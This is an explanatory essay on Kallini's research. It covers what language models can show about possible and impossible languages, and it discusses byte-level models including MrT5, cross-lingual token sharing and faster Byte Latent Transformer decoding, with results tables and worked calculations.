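Kallini set out her own position in a short commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, dated 5 December 2025. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, accept that models differ from people in the data they receive and in how they learn. They think models can still help to explain what makes a language possible, and propose a programme in four phases:

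1. Researchers collect possible and impossible languages. Any language that people actually speak counts as possible. Some impossible ones are far from any real language, but those that are close to real ones may be more useful for theory.
2. They train models on matched pairs, as the 2024 study did. Kallini and Potts say that Xu and Yang reached similar conclusions, and that an earlier paper by Ziv's group gives "a more mixed picture".
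3. They work out which inductive biases produced the results, and use them to frame claims about human biases.
4. They change the models' design, training text or training objective to separate possible from impossible languages better, and then return to the second phase.

The third phase depends on what Kallini and Potts call linking hypotheses, which are explicit claims about how a property of a model corresponds to a property of human cognition. Without one, a difference in perplexity describes only the model. One linking hypothesis would be "high perplexity means that a child could never acquire the language". A weaker one would be "high perplexity means that people would learn the language slowly". The same experiment could support one of these hypotheses and not the other.

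Their main example is memory. A transformer can directly access earlier words, so it remembers long stretches of text nearly perfectly, which people can't do. Kallini and Potts suggest weakening this ability, which might strengthen models' preference for keeping related words close together and so bring them nearer to human language. This proposal depends on the hypothesis that a model's memory corresponds in some way to a person's.

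Kallini and Potts also question what it means to learn a language. A language model has no built-in point at which it has learned one. Researchers could define such a point, redesign the models to have one, or accept that learning comes in degrees. They prefer the last option because they regard human language learning as "gradient and fluid" too. Their critics disagree. Hunter explains the usual view among linguists that a child's development would never produce a counting language, however long it went on. A model that learns such a language somewhat more slowly shows at most a weak form of that limit.

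They respond to Hunter's objection by citing him on the importance of constituents and asking which kinds of model would show the difference he describes between counting rules and constituent rules. They don't defend the old comparison. His examples would also be a demanding test of their memory proposal, because a model with a short memory might struggle with any marker far from its verb, including one that a constituent rule puts there. In that case, shortening the model's memory would make it favor relationships between nearby words without making it learn more like a human.

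Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026) have since tested two linking hypotheses in *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?*, which won the best paper award at CoNLL, a conference on computational language learning. The first hypothesis is that impossible languages leave a learner with a poor sense of what is grammatical, and the second is that they leave it unable to produce the language well. Janarthan and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on altered versions of English and tested their sense of grammar with pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. Performance on this test fell only gradually as information locality decreased. Generation suffered far more, and the models produced substantially fewer good sentences at longer lengths.

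Janarthan and colleagues suggest that such languages may not exist because speakers couldn't pass them on. If each generation produced long sentences badly, the next would have poor examples to learn from. This account is plausible, but it isn't Chomsky's. Hunter says explicitly that linguists mean no child would develop a counting language in the first place, not that one would die out through faulty transmission.

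### Does this answer Bowers and Mitchell?

Kallini and Potts write that the cases where models match people and the cases where they don't are both valuable. Futrell and Mahowald adopted this view in April 2026, noting that they had co-authored the 2024 study. They think the useful question is what a model's successes and failures reveal about the biases that support language learning, and that a model can be informative even if it can also learn impossible languages. They expect those biases to be mostly soft preferences, though some may be innate and specific to language.

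This mostly changes the question. Bowers and Mitchell ask whether today's language models are adequate models of how people learn. Kallini and Potts's commentary doesn't show that they are, and a programme to redesign the models rather implies that they are not. The models can still be useful even if Bowers and Mitchell are right. Researchers can use a model that lacks some human limit to see what learning looks like without it, then add a candidate limit and see what changes. Xu and colleagues similarly say that if the transformers in their experiment had shown no preference for common word orders, that would have been some evidence that people need a special mechanism to have one.

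If every result is informative, the research programme can never fail. The 2024 study could have failed, because if models had learned possible and impossible languages equally well, that would have supported Chomsky. Now the programme can fail only if researchers commit to their linking hypotheses before they see the results. The fourth phase adds another problem, because if researchers keep adjusting a model until it rejects the impossible languages on their list, its success on that list proves little. Kallini and Potts hope eventually to use models as evidence about languages whose status is uncertain. A model would first have to correctly classify clear cases that were not used in designing it.

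## Models that read bytes, and the effects of tokenization

In the 2024 study, the tokenizer made TokenHop easier than WordHop for GPT-2. Much of Kallini's later work is about how tokenizers affect language models and whether models can do without them.

Tokenizers handle misspellings badly. A tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "happi" and "ness" can't use "happi" when someone types "unhapiness", and may produce four or five short fragments instead. The model then receives a largely different sequence of numbers because of a typo that a human reader hardly notices.

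Tokenizers also treat languages unequally. A language that is rare in the text used to build the vocabulary gets few entries of its own, so the same sentence takes more tokens in that language than in English. Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, so some users pay more for the same content.

A byte-level model avoids both problems by reading bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store text. In the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte, a Greek or Arabic letter two, and most Thai, Hindi and Chinese characters three. These 256 values cover every script, and a typo changes only a byte or two. But a token typically holds about four bytes, so a byte-level model has to process about four times as many positions as one that reads tokens. Part of a transformer's work is comparing each position with the others, and four times as many positions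 require sixteen times as many comparisons.

### MrT5: deleting positions inside the model

ByT5, a byte-level model that Google researchers published in 2022, illustrates this trade-off. Its encoder reads the whole input, and its decoder writes the output one byte at a time. It performs about as well as mT5, its token-based counterpart, on several tasks, but can be up to ten times slower in use. In *MrT5*, Kallini, Murty and colleagues (2024) modified ByT5 to drop many of the positions partway through the encoder. They presented the work at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025.

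The encoder of the smallest ByT5 model has twelve layers. In MrT5, the first three process every byte. By then the numbers for each position also carry information about its neighbours, so the model can drop some positions without losing everything they contained. A small component called the delete gate then scores each position:

gate value = −30 × σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers for that position, w and b are values learned in training, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A gate value near 0 means "keep", and one near −30 means "delete". The gate adds fewer than 3,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) to a model with 300 million.

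During training, MrT5 adds each position's gate value to the score that determines how much attention later layers pay to that position. Adding −30 shrinks the position's weight by a factor of about ten trillion, so the later layers effectively ignore it. Kallini and her co-authors call this soft deletion. It suits training, which measures how small changes to the parameters would affect the model's errors, whereas removal is all or nothing. Soft deletion saves no time, because the position is still there. When the trained model is in use, it switches to hard deletion, removing every position with a gate value below −15. The remaining nine encoder layers and the decoder then work with a shorter sequence.

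The model needs a reason to delete anything, since more information generally helps it predict. Kallini and her co-authors therefore added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = prediction loss + α × average gate value

Gate values are negative, so deleting more positions lowers the total. The number α sets how much deletion is worth compared with accurate prediction. Researchers can fix α by hand or choose a target, such as deleting half of all positions, and let a controller adjust it during training:

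new α = max(0, α + c × (target rate − current rate))

If the model deletes 40% of positions and the target is 50%, α rises, which increases the reward for deletion. The constant c is small, so α changes gradually.

With this design, the model could earn the full reward for deletion without ignoring anything, because attention weights are relative and adding −30 to every score leaves them unchanged. Kallini and her co-authors fixed this by changing the attention formula so that all the weights can fall towards zero together.

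They first checked the gate on artificial tasks. In one, a small model had to copy random letters without the vowels, which made up 19% of the input. The gate deleted 18.9% of positions, most of them vowels and none of them consonants, and the model copied 99.6% of the sequences perfectly. With a larger α, the gate deleted 51% of positions, including many consonants, and the share of sequences copied perfectly fell to 77.5%. In a harder task, the model had to replace each "ABC" with "D", so it needed to combine letters before dropping any. It learned to delete the "B" with little loss of accuracy. When it deleted about twice as many positions, accuracy fell from 97.7% to 85.3%.

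For the main experiments, they started from the trained ByT5 and continued training for 5,000 steps on text in fifteen languages. At similar rates of deletion, MrT5 was better at filling in missing text than versions that deleted positions at random, removed the ends of words or merged neighbouring positions. Deleting half the positions cut running time by 32%. In a larger version with 36 encoder layers, where the three full-length layers make up a smaller share of the encoder, it cut running time by 45%.

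They then trained the models further on four tasks, including XNLI, TyDi QA and a word search. In XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained the models on this task in English and tested them in fifteen languages. In TyDi QA, the model answers questions about a passage, in nine languages. In the word search, the model gets a definition and has to find the matching word spelled backwards in a string of letters.

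| Task | ByT5 score | MrT5 score | Positions deleted | Running time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 64.7% | 65.3% | 55.6% | 45.1% |
| TyDi QA (exact answers) | 69.9% | 68.3% | 47.5% | 33.3% |
| Spelling correction | 66.7% | 63.2% | 50.5% | 22.3% |
| Word search | 76.6% | 72.0% | 74.5% | 59.3% |

MrT5's small lead on XNLI comes largely from Urdu, where it scored 5.6 points higher than ByT5. It did slightly worse in six languages, including English. The losses on the two character-level tasks are more concerning, because handling spelling is one of the main reasons to use bytes. On spelling errors that the model could correct only by using context, accuracy fell from 49.4% to 44.2%.

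The XNLI results also show that reading bytes doesn't equalize processing time across languages. The test uses translations of the same sentences, yet ByT5 took 2.8 times as long on Thai as on English because each Thai character needs three bytes. MrT5's gate, which was not given the language of the text, deleted 67% of the positions in Thai and 50% in English, reducing the ratio to 2.1.

### Shared tokens in different languages

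A byte-level model uses the same 256 units for every language. Multilingual tokenizers also use some of the same tokens for different languages, and researchers disagree about whether this is good. "Actor" means the same thing in English and Spanish, but "pie" means "foot" in Spanish. Such false friends might confuse a model, and some tokenizer designers have tried to reduce the overlap.

In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models on English paired with Spanish, German, Turkish, Chinese, Arabic or Swahili. They trained four models for each pair, 24 in all, each about the size of GPT-2 small. In the first model, the two languages shared every token that occurs in both. In the second, they shared only the half of those tokens with the most similar meanings, and in the third, only the half with the least similar meanings. In the fourth,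 they shared no tokens.

All 24 models used the same tokenizer, so they all split the text in the same places. To stop two languages from sharing a token, Kallini and her co-authors gave the token a different number in the second language. If "pie" is number 500 in English and the vocabulary has 250,000 entries, it becomes number 250,500 in Spanish. The model's input then no longer shows that the two words are spelled alike. Earlier studies often compared different tokenizers, which also differ in how finely they split words and how often each token occurs.

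The models then learned the XNLI task in English only. The table shows their accuracy in the other language, where guessing would give about 33%:

| Language | All shared | Similar meanings shared | Dissimilar meanings shared | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.6% | 42.7% |
| German | 69.4% | 70.0% | 69.3% | 35.0% |
| Turkish | 49.5% | 56.1% | 52.3% | 37.8% |
| Chinese | 63.3% | 60.4% | 55.9% | 36.4% |
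| Arabic | 61.3% | 61.1% | 49.4% | 32.9% |
| Swahili | 48.2% | 49.3% | 43.5% | 33.8% |

Without shared tokens, the models transferred little or nothing of what they had learned in English. Even sharing only the dissimilar tokens helped in every language. Tokens with similar meanings helped more relative to their number, since they made up only 10 to 20% of the text, compared with as much as 80% for the dissimilar ones. A question-answering test in five of the languages gave similar results, and accuracy in English hardly depended on which tokens, if any, were shared.

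False friends did affect the models' internal representations. In the four languages more distant from English, models that shared only tokens with dissimilar meanings represented those tokens as more alike across the two languages than tokens with similar meanings. Turkish is also an exception to the general rule that more sharing is better, because models that shared everything did worse there than models that shared either half alone.

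Kallini and colleagues conclude that tokenizer designers should stop trying to reduce token overlap between languages and work on other problems, such as how many tokens each language needs. The results support this for small models trained on English and another language, though the comparison with no sharing is extreme because it separates even numerals, names and punctuation marks, which no real tokenizer would do. The results also do not show that sharing bytes helps in the same way, since a single byte carries far less meaning than a word.

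### Faster generation with the Byte Latent Transformer

MrT5 shortens what a model reads, but it still writes one byte at a time. Kallini and researchers at Meta's FAIR laboratory addressed the writing problem in *Fast Byte Latent Transformer*. They started from the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), which Pagnoni and colleagues at Meta introduced in December 2024.

BLT groups bytes into patches of varying length, about four bytes on average and at most eight. A small separate model estimates how hard each next byte is to predict, and a new patch begins where the prediction becomes uncertain. After "The capital of France is Pa", for example, the remaining letters of "Paris" are easy to predict and can go into one patch.

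The main model has three parts. A small encoder turns the bytes of each patch into a single list of numbers. A large transformer, the global model, processes these lists and predicts what the next patch should contain. A small decoder turns that prediction into bytes. The global model runs only once per patch, but the decoder runs once for every byte. In the version with about 3 billion parameters, the global model has 2.82 billion, the decoder 160 million and the encoder 26 million.

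Each run is costly because the computer has to move the parameters from memory to the processor. When a model serves one user at a time, this traffic often takes longer than the calculations. Kallini and colleagues propose three ways to reduce it:

- **BLT-D** fills in a block of 4, 8 or 16 bytes in parallel. The decoder starts with a fully masked block and predicts every byte at once. It keeps the predictions it is confident about, for instance those with a probability above 70%, and repeats the process for the rest. To learn this, the model practises on blocks with some bytes masked at random, alongside ordinary next-byte prediction.
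- **BLT-S** lets the decoder of an ordinary BLT write 8 or 16 bytes ahead without waiting for the global model. The full model then checks the draft in one run, keeps everything up to the first mistake and corrects that byte. It needs no extra training.
- **BLT-DV** combines the two. The model drafts a block as in BLT-D and then checks it with its own next-byte predictions.

BLT-S produces exactly the same text as ordinary BLT if the model always picks its most probable byte. Kallini and her co-authors tested only that setting.

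They did not measure actual speed. They counted how often each part of the model ran and estimated the memory traffic with a formula:

traffic in gigabytes = 2 × [decoder runs × decoder size + encoder runs × (encoder size + global model size)]

Sizes are in billions of parameters, and the 2 is there because each parameter takes two bytes of memory. The encoder and the global model always run together. On MBPP, a test of short Python programs, the 3-billion-parameter BLT needed on average 256 decoder runs and 222 runs of the other two parts:

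2 × [256 × 0.160 + 222 × (0.026 + 2.82)] ≈ 1,346 GB

BLT-D with blocks of 16 needed 55 and 16:

2 × [55 × 0.160 + 16 × (0.026 + 2.82)] ≈ 109 GB

That is a cut of 92%. The paper's own figure for ordinary BLT is 1,349 GB, a small difference that comes from rounding the model sizes. The same calculation gives the results for the other methods, again with 16 bytes at a time:

| Method | Decoder runs | Encoder and global runs | Estimated traffic | Cut | MBPP problems solved |
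|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLT | 256 | 222 | 1,349 GB | – | 29.6% |
| BLT-D | 55 | 16 | 109 GB | 92% | 15.8% |
| BLT-S | 302 | 37 | 311 GB | 77% | 29.6% |
| BLT-DV | 56 | 41 | 251 GB | 81% | 19.0% |

BLT-D made a large saving, but it solved only slightly more than half as many problems as BLT. On HumanEval, another programming test, its score fell from 22.6% to 9.8%. Translation scores fell less. The French-to-English score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 40.7 to 34.1. Smaller blocks are a better compromise. With blocks of four, BLT-D solved 26.0% of the MBPP problems and still cut the estimated traffic by 71%.

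Checking the drafts recovers only part of the loss, because BLT-DV checks them with BLT-D, and learning to fill in blocks made BLT-D worse at ordinary next-byte prediction. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, BLT-D with blocks of 16 scored 66.9%, compared with 74.3% for BLT.

MBPP is also the most favourable of the four tests for the headline figures. BLT started a new patch for almost every byte there, 222 times in 256 bytes, which made the baseline unusually high. If BLT had averaged its normal four bytes per patch, it would have needed about 446 GB, and BLT-D's cut would have been 76%. On the other three tests, BLT-S saved between 59% and 63% without changing the output, which is arguably the most useful result in the paper.

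Real savings could be smaller because the formula leaves out the small model that places the patch boundaries and assumes that loading parameters is the main bottleneck. That assumption is reasonable for a model on someone's own computer, but a busy server can use each load of the parameters for many users at once, so it would save less. Kallini and her co-authors name the lack of speed measurements as their main limitation.

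### Byte-level results in late 2026

Other groups have since found stronger evidence in favor of byte-level models, although the compute they require remains a problem. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared byte-level and token-based transformers of up to 3 billion parameters. The byte-level models predicted text better than token-based models of the same size, but always worse than those trained with the same amount of compute. On CUTE, a test of tasks such as inserting letters into words, a byte-level model with 1 billion parameters scored 99.6%, compared with 76.4% for its token-based counterpart.

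Longer training may favour byte-level models. In *Breaking the Token Ceiling*, Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), four of whom had also worked on *Fast Byte Latent Transformer*, trained small models, some of them to imitate a larger one. Token-based models were ahead at first but levelled off, and byte-level models eventually overtook them, though they needed roughly five to six times as much computation for the same text. The researchers predicted a final advantage of up to 4% by extrapolating beyond the training runs.

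BLT's patches also have a drawback. In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained models that process every byte in every layer and others that do most of their processing on whole words, as BLT does on patches. In their larger experiment, the plain byte-level model averaged 76.6% on CUTE. The design closest to BLT scored 54.9%, though it ran almost twice as fast. MrT5's loss of accuracy on spelling was a milder version of the same trade-off.

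Drafting ahead might make plain byte-level models more efficient to run without grouping their bytes. Wang and colleagues, who cite Kallini's work with Meta, found that a byte-level model accepted 3.4 times as many drafted units per check as a token-based one. But each token held about four bytes, so the two models probably accepted about the same amount of text per check.
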